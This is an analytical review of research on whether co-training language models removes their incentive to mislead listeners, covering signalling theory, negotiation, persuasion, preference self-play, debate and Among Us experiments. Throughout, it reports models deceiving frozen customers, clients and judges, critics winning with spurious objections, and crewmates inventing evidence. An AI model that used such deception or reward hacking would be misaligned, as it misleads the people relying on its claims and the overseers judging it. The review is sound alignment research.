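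Slow partners also occur in practice. The simulated customer in the telesales experiment learned much more slowly than the sales agent, and most language-model training uses partners that don't learn at all.

A patient receiver might do better than a fast one. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the sender also cares about future rewards, a receiver willing to punish unwanted messages could eventually get the policy it prefers. Neither conjecture has a proof, and they did not simulate either case.

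### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), the receiver is also a Q-learner. There are six possible numbers, six messages and eleven choices for the receiver. Neither learner remembers earlier rounds, and both gradually stop experimenting. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of many levels of bias.

Nearly all of the learners reached equilibrium. The sender gave almost perfect information when its bias was close to zero, and less as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They babbled only when babbling was the only equilibrium. This result is more favorable to premise 4 than the escalator is. The receiver also does better than the theory alone would suggest, since babbling is always an equilibrium.

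These learners most likely settled, when the other sender did not, because they stopped experimenting. The escalator needs a sender that keeps trying unused messages and so discovers how the receiver now interprets them. But the two studies also differ in the receiver's behaviour and in the number of values, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Methods such as GRPO keep sampling different responses throughout training, so in this respect they are closer to the sender that never settles.

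The number of values matters because it limits how slight an exaggeration can be. With six values, neighbours are 0.2 apart. A sender with a bias of 0.05 would rather tell the truth than have the receiver choose a value 0.2 too high, so complete honesty is an equilibrium. With 21 values, neighbours are 0.05 apart and the same sender would exaggerate. Ordinary language has fine gradations between "the car is fine" and "the car is perfect", so a small conflict of interest may be enough to make exaggeration worthwhile.

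The studies' results on experimentation also differ. Condorelli and Furlan's learners came closer to the most informative equilibrium when they experimented for longer. In Calvano and colleagues' study, reducing experimentation more slowly eventually left the biased sender worse off. A developer therefore can't assume that longer experimentation will improve communication.

In one of Condorelli and Furlan's variations, where low numbers were more likely than high ones, the sender did better than under babbling but the receiver did worse. This can't happen at equilibrium, because the receiver could get its babbling payoff by ignoring every message. At least some of those learners must therefore have stopped short of equilibrium, with the receiver still making a mistake that lowered its payoff. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation. They suspect that the receiver had several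 equally good choices for some messages, which might have let the sender manipulate it.

### Negotiators that ignored each other

Earlier work with neural networks had suggested that selfish learners wouldn't communicate at all. In *Emergent Communication Through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knows only how much it values the items, not how much the other does. They take turns for four to ten rounds, and either can end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest proposal. If neither accepts, both get nothing.

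In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. In others the proposals were hidden, and the agents could exchange only strings of symbols that had no fixed meaning and were not binding. Selfish agents learned to compromise when they could see the proposals. When they had only the symbols, they mostly repeated the same one, and one agent or the other got all the items, at random. Their rewards oscillated during training. Together they earned 75% of the best possible total, compared with 77% when they could not communicate.

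Agents rewarded for their combined result did use the symbols, and earned 99% of the best total, up from 95% without communication. Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They linked the selfish agents' failure to Crawford and Sobel's theory, but that theory rules out informative messages only when the conflict of interest is large. In Condorelli and Furlan's later simulations, selfish learners communicated when the conflict was moderate. Further work on the negotiation game found that messages become informative only if both agents benefit, and that a slight change to the game got competing agents to communicate.

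The oscillating rewards show that behaviour can be unstable even when agents don't communicate. Rewards are also a poor measure of whether agents are communicating. Garrido-Merchán recommends checking separately whether messages depend on what the sender privately knows and whether the receiver's actions depend on the messages. In the used-car game, a seller that calls every car "good" fails the first check, and a buyer that never buys fails the second.

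Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents would talk more usefully if they met repeatedly and could punish each other for misleading messages. But their agents had no memory of earlier games. Most language models in training also start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

### Exaggeration in evolving populations

Biologists similarly ask how animals come to signal to one another despite conflicting interests. Their models replace a learner with a population in which successful strategies spread. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* explains that replicator dynamics, the standard equation for this process, can also describe imitation or a limiting case of reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán gives the exact result for one simple learning rule, which follows the equation over any fixed period as its steps become very small.

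In *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, Krieger (2023) simulated speakers who want a stronger response than listeners want to give, like a chick begging for more food than its mother should provide. The model has three levels of need (0, 1/2 and 1), three words and five possible responses. At the start, speakers use a different word for each level, and listeners understand every word correctly. New speakers and listeners learn from successful members of the previous generation, with some errors and occasional mutations.

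Speakers begin to use the strongest word for moderate needs, and listeners then respond to it less strongly. The population tended to keep all three words when speakers wanted a response that was on average less than 1/6 higher than the listeners' ideal, two when the difference was between 1/6 and 1/3, and only one when it was greater. Krieger found that the most common languages were usually the most informative ones that an equilibrium could support, as in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations.

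The same process seems to affect intensifiers such as "very" and "so". As people overuse one, listeners discount it and speakers adopt another. Krieger's data on English show speakers constantly recycling such words. In both cases, exaggeration continues indefinitely without listeners becoming more credulous.

Evolutionary models also show that an honest equilibrium may be hard to reach even where one exists. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, one animal decides whether to give up a resource to another that may be in need. The second animal can ask for the resource with a signal that lowers its own fitness. If the signal lowers fitness enough, only animals in need should send it. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* generated 1,000 random versions of this game, all with an honest equilibrium of this kind, and started each from 1,000 random populations.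 In almost half the versions, only an extremely small share of the starting populations evolved honest signalling.

*Maynard Smith revisited* cites earlier work by Huttegger and Zollman, who found that under some conditions, an equilibrium with mixed strategies was more likely to evolve than the honest one. When *Maynard Smith revisited* applied reinforcement learning to signalling, the strategy that emerged was to donate only to animals that did not signal, a possibility that earlier studies had often left out. Learners may therefore not use a signal as its designer intended, and a developer who tests only for the intended meaning could miss the communication.

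### Lies that pay only some of the time

The argument for co-training can still hold in some cases where training doesn't converge. In the used-car cycle, lying is profitable in one phase and unprofitable in the next, and the average exploitation gain is zero. Training strengthens the lie for a while and then weakens it, so the pressure to mislead never disappears but doesn't build up.

Lying can still be profitable if training stops at the wrong moment. A buyer saved when trust is highest buys half the cars called "good". A seller who lies about every bad car then earns 0.1 a round more than an honest one and lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.25. The same seller would earn 0.1 less than an honest one from a buyer saved when trust is lowest. Both buyers come from the same training run, and neither is at equilibrium.

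A developer could avoid relying on a buyer from one point in training by saving buyers throughout a full cycle and choosing one at random for each conversation. On average, these buyers buy 30% of the cars called "good", so a seller that can't tell them apart gains nothing by lying. In the game without a penalty, the latest buyer was safer than a random past one, because only the early buyers were credulous. Which choice is safer therefore depends on whether buyers become gullible repeatedly or only early in training.

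Saving old versions would not help in the same way with the escalator, because a receiver needs to know what the words mean now, and an old receiver would interpret the sender's messages by their earlier meanings. An up-to-date receiver gets more information than it would at equilibrium, but only while it is paired with the sender it has been following.

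## Why most language-model training does not reach equilibrium

The receivers in the signalling simulations kept adapting to the sender, but most language models train against a frozen partner. Longer training only brings the model closer to a best response to that partner, and misleading the partner remains profitable.

### A negotiator with one opponent

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, from April 2026, explains why a developer might want a frozen partner. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to haggle over consumer goods. The buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller has a secret minimum. They can send each other any message, but only formal offers are binding. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 held with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1, which did not learn.

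A fixed opponent makes learning simpler and avoids the risk that two models adapting to each other will settle into a degenerate pattern. The researchers also thought GPT-4.1 bargained well enough to be worth learning from.

GPT-4.1 showed a weakness, however, in a separate tournament. The researchers paired existing models in negotiations where the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so any deal would lose money for someone. As a seller facing OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 agreed to a losing price in 11.5% of them. Because GPT-4.1 was frozen while the Qwen models trained, it could not have learned to avoid such deals.

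The Qwen models never learned to exploit GPT-4.1, which made almost no losing deals with them at any stage. Their reward gave them no incentive to press an opponent into a bad deal, and it favoured closing deals over holding out because walking away earned no outcome reward. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 49.3% of feasible deals after the imitation stage and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Its share of the gains from the deals it closed was 39.4% before any training and 40.2% at the end.

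A learner can still gain by exploiting a frozen partner, but it may not discover how. The study measured prices and deals rather than honesty. It recommends training the learner against a range of opponents, or against earlier versions of itself, so that the learner doesn't merely exploit one opponent's habits.

### Audiences and clients that never learn

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o mini generated the responses of the whole audience, using 20 personas. Each persona read two messages, such as two sales pitches for the same product, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, for a single pass on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

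The audience never learns, because it gets no reward and sees only the pitches. It can't compare the pitches with the product description or find out how a purchase turned out.

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons El and Zou highlight. After training with comments, the Llama seller won 55.9% of contests against its untrained self, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people also preferred its descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The largest relative rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

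These figures don't show that lying produced the sales. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 points of the Llama seller's 5.9-point gain. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under the basic method, while its sales barely changed. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from the basic method and the second from the version with comments. The exploitation gain could therefore be small, but nothing in this training counteracts a false claim that happens to appear in a winning pitch, because the audience will be just as willing to believe it next time.

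Lying was far more common in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, March 2026), which simulated bidding for contracts. Two agents compete for a job, and each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say and picks a winner. Another copy of GPT-4o, which can see the profiles, counts the false claims. After one session, a bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. It does this only once, and its weights don't change.

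The client doesn't learn either, and it never finds out whether the winner could do the work. When the instructions didn't mention deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 8% to 44% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 52% to 68%. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. One rewrite with an unchanging client can't establish that, because a client that learned from failed contracts might start to distrust bold promises. The experiment also lacks an honest bidder for comparison, so it can't measure the exploitation gain. Even when the researchers steered bidders towards honesty, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims a session by the auditor's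 count, and Gemini won every contract.

### Self-play in front of a frozen judge

Some methods do train a language model against itself, but the opponent is a rival speaker, and the listener remains frozen. In preference self-play, two policies answer the same prompt, and a preference model, which estimates which answer a person would prefer, decides the winner. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) look for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. The two sides' win rates always add to 1, so many of the guarantees for zero-sum games apply.

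*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing preference model, PairRM, as the judge in this game. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters and stays fixed, while one of the models trained on its judgments has 7 billion.

To see what equilibrium means here, suppose two copies of a model describe the same bad car. The judge prefers "good" to an honest "bad" 80% of the time, and picks at random if the descriptions match. These are the first copy's win rates:

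| First copy | Second copy says "bad" | Second copy says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Says "bad" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Says "good" | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Training then goes as follows:

1. While the second copy is honest, the first can raise its win rate from 0.5 to 0.8 by lying.
2. The second copy now wins only 0.2 by being honest, and can get back to 0.5 by lying too.
3. With both copies lying, either would drop to 0.2 by returning to honesty, so neither changes. The two copies are at equilibrium.
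4. The judge still prefers "good" 80% of the time, because nothing has updated it.

Each copy has zero exploitability, since no rival can beat it more than half the time. But its exploitation gain from misleading the judge is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, because its win rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 if it alone were honest. Together, the two copies win no more than two honest copies would. The person who relies on the winning description bears the loss. The average reward is 0.5 both before and after the copies learn to lie, so the developer cannot detect the lying from it.

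Premise 5, that equilibrium leaves no error to exploit, applies only to the players' errors. The judge here is part of the game's rules, and training adapts the players to those rules.

A better judge would help. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends less on which answers it was trained on than an ordinary reward model does, and that with unlimited data it would give the exact probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. But if people tend to prefer a confident false answer that they can't check, a perfect model of their preferences would score that answer higher too. Developers can also retrain the judge on new answers from time to time, so that it keeps learning, though slowly, but retraining corrects only the errors that the people labelling those answers notice.

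Self-play can still produce answers that judges rate higher. In Munos and colleagues' text-summarisation experiments, with the model PaLM 2 as judge, the self-play policy beat one trained only against the fixed starting model in 79% of comparisons. A policy trained against a blend of its current and starting versions beat plain self-play in 59%.

Continuing to train against the same judge can eventually make a model worse. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran Wu and colleagues' method for more iterations and found that scores on a chat benchmark declined. They suspect that the model had drifted towards answers that PairRM misjudges. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best win rate in nine iterations was 29.2%. With a penalty, the model reached 35.4% by the third iteration. The benchmark measures general quality, so we can't tell from these results how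 much of the problem was dishonesty.

### An opponent with a reason to expose the lie

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the second player is an opponent. The two agents argue in front of a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both agents should try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium. The judge can then stay frozen, because each agent has a reason to point out the other's lies.

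In the car example, one copy of the model describes the bad car and another criticises the description. If the speaker lies, the critic explains what is wrong with the car, and the judge rejects the lie with probability c. If the speaker is honest, the critic has to invent an objection, which the judge accepts with probability f. An honest speaker therefore wins with probability 1 − f and a lying one with probability 1 − c, so the exploitation gain from lying is f − c.

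With c = 0.7 and f = 0.2, an honest speaker wins 80% of the time and a lying one 30%. Training would favour honesty, even though the judge would still believe an unchallenged lie. But if the critic finds a trick that works equally well against true and false statements, f equals c, and the speaker has no reason to be honest.

The critic may go on lying even when debate works as intended, because an invented objection to an honest speaker wins 20% of the time, while agreeing would presumably never win. Under Irving and colleagues' proposal, developers can use only the first agent's answer after training, which limits the harm a dishonest critic can do.

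Debate also needs a critic who can find out the truth. In the original used-car game, only the seller knows whether the car is good, so a critic with the buyer's information could not refute a lie about it. Two copies of a model have the same general knowledge, but neither has access to facts that appear only in the other's prompt.

Even a well-informed critic has to persuade the judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) leaves open whether honest arguments would win most often, and says this depends on the questions, the judges and the length of the debate. Some true positions may be hard to defend because they are complicated. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on training to bring the debaters to an approximate equilibrium, so premise 4 matters here too.

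### Debate training in practice

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. One model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved each problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge, reading both and voting eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge was not updated during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

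When Alice trained without Bob, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so it was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. With Bob, accuracy took much longer to fall. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without Bob, and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Weakening the judge sped up exploitation, but an extra round of debate compensated for this.

This is good evidence that an opponent can reduce the profit from misleading a frozen judge, at least where answers are right or wrong and the critic can check the working. But in early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In the car example, this corresponds to f rising nearly to c. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left Bob too little room to explain an error. Kenton and colleagues think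 that debate training without such restrictions will probably lead to exploiting the judge by default.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suggest that the results differed partly because Wells's model could already solve most of its easier problems before training.

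Not all judges benefit from hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help them. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

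One proposed defence against systematic errors is to use several judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges produced a significant improvement. When similar models discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. None of these debaters had trained against their judges, which would have given them more opportunity to find the judges' weaknesses.

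The difficulty may also grow as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which the success rate fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger. This included debate, which had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and model.

### Few updates

Even if a developer trained every party on a suitable reward, training might stop long before it reached equilibrium. Training in the negotiation study ran for at most 200 steps of reinforcement learning. El and Zou made one pass through their data, and Ying and colleagues' bidders revised their instructions once. Rudolph and colleagues trained their learners for 10 million steps, in games far smaller than open-ended conversation.

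Training several roles can also slow learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. As expected, accuracy took longer to peak than it did without Bob.

A short training run can be enough to improve a benchmark score. Reaching equilibrium is much harder, because each side has to find the other's mistakes and then adapt when the other corrects them.

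### Penalties that move the equilibrium

Developers often penalise a model for moving away from the starting model. This penalty helps preserve its language skills and keeps it close to answers that the judge can assess, but it also changes the game, as a reward for randomness does. Munos and colleagues prove that their preference game with such a penalty has a single equilibrium. Tang and colleagues' method converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which can differ from the original game's.

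*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one. In the example with two copies and no critic, suppose the starting model calls a bad car "good" 10% of the time. Each copy maximises its win rate minus τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, so τ sets the strength of the penalty. Lying always wins 0.3 more than honesty against the same rival. At equilibrium, the odds of lying are therefore the starting odds multiplied by e^(0.3/τ):

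| Strength of penalty (τ) | Bad cars called "good" at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

A strong penalty keeps an honest starting model fairly honest, but lying still gains 0.3 from the judge's error in every row. If the developer later weakened the penalty, training would push the rate of lying up again, so a low rate does not prove that lying is no longer rewarded.

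A penalty on the listener can also preserve credulity. Suppose a car buyer starts out buying 99% of the cars called "good", then faces a seller that calls every car "good". The buyer loses 1/2 per purchase on average, and without a penalty it would learn to stop buying. With τ = 0.2, it maximises its penalised reward by still buying 89% of the time, and with τ = 0.1, by buying 40% of the time. Both sides could then be at equilibrium in the penalised game while the seller still profits from lying.

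Removing the penalty may not be an option. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that plain self-play may need a strong penalty to guarantee convergence, because the best response keeps changing as the opponent learns. Its method solves a series of games with stronger temporary penalties so that the original game doesn't need a strong one, but the policy still converges to the equilibrium of a penalised game.

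### One model in both roles

Self-play for language models often uses one set of weights for both sides, with different prompts. This saves memory, and in debate the critic improves along with the speaker. But an update that improves one role can make the other worse.

The two roles may also have the same blind spots. A model that doesn't recognise an argument as misleading may fail to object to it when acting as the critic. Tseng and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Go. Habits could also carry over between roles, because the critic and the speaker share weights. If the critic learns to win with invented objections, the speaker might become less honest too.

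Using separate models would avoid the shared weights, but the players would still need to be kept balanced. Kenton and colleagues call balancing multi-agent training "critical", in a rare public statement on this problem from a major laboratory in 2026. They believe theirs is the first evidence that training debaters with reinforcement learning reduces exploitation of a frozen judge. Their experiment used one set of weights for two roles, which is far from a league of many separate learners.

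### More than one equilibrium

Even if training converges, honesty may depend on which equilibrium it reaches. Suppose the judge of the two car descriptions can't tell a true one from a false one and picks at random. Without a penalty for lying, each copy then wins half the time however often it lies, so every rate of lying from 0 to 100% is an equilibrium. The starting model and chance determine which equilibrium training reaches.

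Tang and colleagues show with artificial data that self-play without a penalty for moving away from the starting model can collapse onto a single response even when several are equally good. In the car example, adding that penalty, at τ = 0.5 or any other strength, would make the copies lie exactly as often as the starting model did.

### Exploitability that goes unmeasured

Researchers usually report how a trained language model performs against its starting version, on a benchmark, or against a few other models. The negotiation study tested its models against o3-mini, which they had not played against in training. This is a useful check on whether their skills transfer, but o3-mini had not been trained to find their weaknesses.

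Comparing many policies with one another doesn't establish that the best one is at equilibrium. Munos and colleagues compared 14 policies, and one of them beat all 13 others. But in their game, an equilibrium policy can't lose more than half the time to any policy, and a policy outside the comparison could still beat the winner that often. The Go programs also beat almost everyone, but they lost to an adversary that researchers trained specifically against them.

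For preference self-play and debate, even training a new rival against the frozen policy is not a sufficient test, because it would not detect a shared habit of misleading the judge, like that of the two copies in the car example. To find such a habit, developers would have to compare the judge's verdicts with the truth, as Kenton and colleagues did with maths answers. In sales and negotiation, they would have to know which claims were false and what each party would have earned if the speaker had told the truth.

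## Experiments that train both sides of a conversation

A frozen buyer can't learn from being misled, so training a seller against one doesn't test whether a buyer trained on its own reward would make lying unprofitable. A few recent experiments come closer, because the partner also learns or the model plays against itself. Most measured task success, and few checked whether either side still lied.

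### Two models with separate rewards

The experiments that Wang, Cai and colleagues published in August 2026 come closest so far to the co-training that the argument requires. In their telesales task, the seller and the customer are separate Qwen-3.5 models, with either 4 or 9 billion parameters each, so an update to one does not change the other. Both learn from the same conversations, but each has its own reward. GRPO compares each model's scores only with other scores for the same role, and trains the model only on its own words.

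Separate comparisons matter because the two rewards are on different scales. Late in training, the customer usually scored about 0.8 and the seller about 0.3. Compared with their joint average of 0.55, a seller's score of 0.4 would look like a failure, although it is better than usual for the seller. When the researchers pooled the comparisons, the share of test customers who agreed at least once in three calls fell from 89.6% to 78.8%, and the hallucination rate rose from 8.5% to 13.3%. Giving both models the same reward was even worse, because it led to the collusion described earlier.

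Training also keeps a pool of past checkpoints for each role. In 70% of iterations the current seller faces the current customer. In 20% the current seller faces an older customer, and in 10% the current customer faces an older seller. This is a modest version of the checkpoint methods used in game-playing programs. It has no exploiters, so no model is trained specifically to find what the customer will still fall for.

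### Negotiating with unfamiliar partners

The second task is Deal or No Deal, a standard negotiation game in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own values for the items. The players can write whatever they like, including false statements about what they want, and each scores the value of the items it gets. If they don't agree, both score zero.

Wang, Cai and colleagues trained some models against a frozen partner and others in co-trained pairs, then tested them in 1,000 new scenarios. In the results for the 9-billion-parameter models below, the percentage is the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. The second number is the model's average score per negotiation, counting failures as zero, where 1 would mean getting every item every time. (It is the deal rate multiplied by the average score in completed deals.)

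| Model | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against frozen Qwen | 89.7%, 0.68 | 79.4%, 0.29 | 59.6%, 0.19 | 56.3%, 0.34 |
| Trained against frozen DeepSeek | 86.4%, 0.53 | 88.4%, 0.52 | 86.4%, 0.53 | 46.2%, 0.30 |
| Co-trained, first model | 97.4%, 0.55 | 94.8%, 0.56 | 98.4%, 0.57 | 71.9%, 0.50 |
| Co-trained, second model | 97.4%, 0.79 | 92.9%, 0.63 | 92.7%, 0.57 | 70.6%, 0.49 |

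The co-trained models did better with unfamiliar partners. They made deals in 93% to 98% of negotiations with the two outside models and scored more per negotiation than either of the models trained against a frozen partner.

Wang, Cai and colleagues also argue that training against a frozen partner teaches a model to exploit that partner. Their main evidence is that the deal rate fell from 86–90% with the training partner to 46–56% when the model faced a copy of itself. But the deal rate measures coordination as well as exploitation, since two copies of a stubborn negotiator may both hold out and get nothing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no training on the task, reached a deal with itself only 75.3% of the time. The co-trained models' deal rate also fell by about 26 points when they faced copies of themselves instead of their training partners. Some failures may not be strategic, because a deal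 counts only if both sides send matching allocations in a fixed format.

The average scores are better evidence, but they support the claim for only one of the two frozen partners. The model trained against frozen Qwen scored 0.68 with Qwen but 0.29 or less with the outside models, so it had probably learned something that worked specifically on Qwen. The model trained against DeepSeek scored almost exactly the same with GLM-5.2, which it hadn't trained with, as with DeepSeek, so it doesn't seem to have relied on DeepSeek's quirks.

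Co-training did not remove partner-specific gains either. The second co-trained model scored 0.79 with its own partner, compared with 0.57 and 0.63 with outsiders, while its partner scored only 0.55. The pair may have settled into a convention that favoured one side, which can be an equilibrium in a mixed-motive game, or the first model may still have been making a mistake. Telling these apart would have required freezing the second model and training a new partner to do as well as possible against it, which the researchers did not do. They also did not check whether the negotiators' statements to each other were true.

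### A customer who becomes harder to persuade

In the telesales experiment, the seller and customer models first imitated about 50,000 real Chinese sales calls, then practised on 3,000 invented customer profiles. The customer's reward fell to about 0.63 and later rose to about 0.85. The seller's reward rose slightly from 0.30 to 0.32, fell to about 0.25 as the customer became harder to persuade, and then rose above its starting level.

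The researchers also tested versions of the seller saved during training on a fixed simulated customer that had learned only by imitation. A seller trained against a frozen customer got better at persuading this test customer, then levelled off. The co-trained seller improved at first but then got worse, while its own training partner was becoming more resistant. This would be expected if co-training works, because a seller that can no longer profit from an easy customer's mistakes should stop relying on them. The co-trained seller's final results fit poorly with the other explanation, that it was getting worse at selling in general. In calls to 500 new customers played by GPT-5.5, it got at least one agreement from 89.6%, compared with 84.6% for the best seller trained against a frozen customer.

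Some evidence also suggests that changes in the customer's behaviour had slowed. When the researchers compared the wording of different versions of the customer, late versions resembled one another (similarity of about 0.86) more than they resembled early ones (about 0.74). This doesn't establish equilibrium, because two customers can use similar words while one agrees to far more than the other.

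Using several frozen customers would be cheaper than co-training. Wang, Cai and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a large Qwen model, choosing one at random for each scenario. The resulting seller succeeded with 64.2% of the test customers, compared with 62.8% for a seller that had only imitated real calls, and 78.8% and 84.6% for sellers each trained against a single frozen customer. The researchers suggest that lessons from the different customers interfered with one another. They tried only one pool, so a different mix might work better, but a developer can't assume that adding frozen partners will substitute for one that learns.

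### False claims in the sales calls

Telesales is the one task where Wang, Cai and colleagues checked the seller's honesty. They had GPT-5.5 compare its claims with the information it had:

| Seller's training | Success, 4B model | False claims, 4B model | Success, 9B model | False claims, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% | 10.3% | 62.8% | 2.5% |
| One frozen Qwen customer | 37.2% | 9.7% | 78.8% | 13.5% |
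| One frozen DeepSeek customer | 22.4% | 25.5% | 84.6% | 9.9% |
| Three frozen customers | Not reported | Not reported | 64.2% | 8.5% |
| Co-trained customer | 53.4% | 28.6% | 89.6% | 8.5% |

Co-training did not reliably reduce false claims. The smaller co-trained seller had the highest false-claim rate of any 4B model, almost three times that of the one trained against frozen Qwen. The larger co-trained seller made fewer false claims than the sellers trained against a single frozen customer, but it tied with the seller trained against three. Its rate was also more than three times the rate before reinforcement learning.

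The true rates could well be higher. The figures probably come from an audit of these calls, for which the paper prints the instructions. Under those instructions, a claim is false only if it directly contradicts a recorded fact about the car, such as its price, mileage or accident history. Exaggerations don't count, and neither do invented details on points where the seller has no record. But some of the contradictions may be mistakes rather than lies, since a small model can misread its own notes.

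The customer's training gave it little chance to correct this. Its profile covered its budget, its worries and its way of speaking, but not the car's records, so it couldn't tell a false mileage from a true one. It never found out later, because the interaction ended with the call. Its reward depended on behaving like a realistic and sensible customer, not on avoiding a bad purchase. It could learn to resist pressure and vague answers, because it could recognize them during the call, but it had no way to learn which specific facts were false.

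Lying may also have helped the seller very little. Among the existing models that the researchers tested without training, GLM-5.2 succeeded with 85.4% of customers with a false-claim rate of 3.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded with 83.6% with a rate of 26.8%. If false claims helped much, DeepSeek would probably have done better than GLM-5.2. The exploitation gain remains unknown because measuring it would require comparing the same seller with and without its false claims.

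### A game in which listeners learn the truth

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave their listeners much better feedback. They built a text version of the game *Among Us*, in which four crewmates try to finish tasks while one disguised imposter tries to kill them. When a player finds a body, the survivors discuss it, each speaking twice, and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

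Rewarding crewmates only for winning taught them little about discussion, so the experiment added two training signals, one for listening and one for speaking. For listening, every living crewmate answers a question about who the imposter is, before the discussion and after each message, and training moves its answer towards the real imposter. For speaking, a crewmate earns the amount by which its message raises the crewmates' combined belief in the real imposter's guilt. For example, if three crewmates each raise their estimate that the imposter is guilty from 30% to 50%, the speaker earns 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. An imposter earns the amount by which its message lowers that combined belief. With both signals, crewmates won about twice as often as when they were rewarded only for winning.

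The two sides then took turns training against earlier versions of each other. To measure progress, the researchers trained new imposters specifically to beat the current crewmates, and new crewmates specifically to beat the current imposters. The difference between the crewmates' win rates in these two tests estimates the duality gap, the total that both sides could gain by switching to a best response. After a few iterations, the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the training run, and new imposters no longer gained much by training against the crewmates. A win rate close to a half has no special meaning, since the two sides have different tasks.

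This is the best evidence so far that co-training can make language models harder to exploit when they talk to each other. But it comes from a zero-sum game, where theory is most favourable, and from a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. The new imposters were also imperfect attackers, so the crewmates may have had weaknesses that nobody found, as KataGo did.

Yet both sides went on lying. Sarkar and colleagues describe imposters who copied the crewmates' way of talking and accused someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever other players claimed, so they sometimes helped the imposter. This resembles the betting game, in which the liar lies only some of the time and the listener is sometimes fooled but can't do better by never believing anyone. Nobody counted the lies, so it is impossible to say whether the imposters lied at the equilibrium rate.

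The crewmates lied to their own team-mates too, often making up evidence to get enough votes against the real imposter. They did this because an invented sighting earned the same speaking reward as a real one if it made the others suspect the right player. These lies usually helped the listeners, so a listener trained to win had no reason to resist them. The argument for co-training covers only lies that harm the listener, so it gives no reason to expect helpful lies to disappear. Sarkar and colleagues consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend further work on truthfulness.

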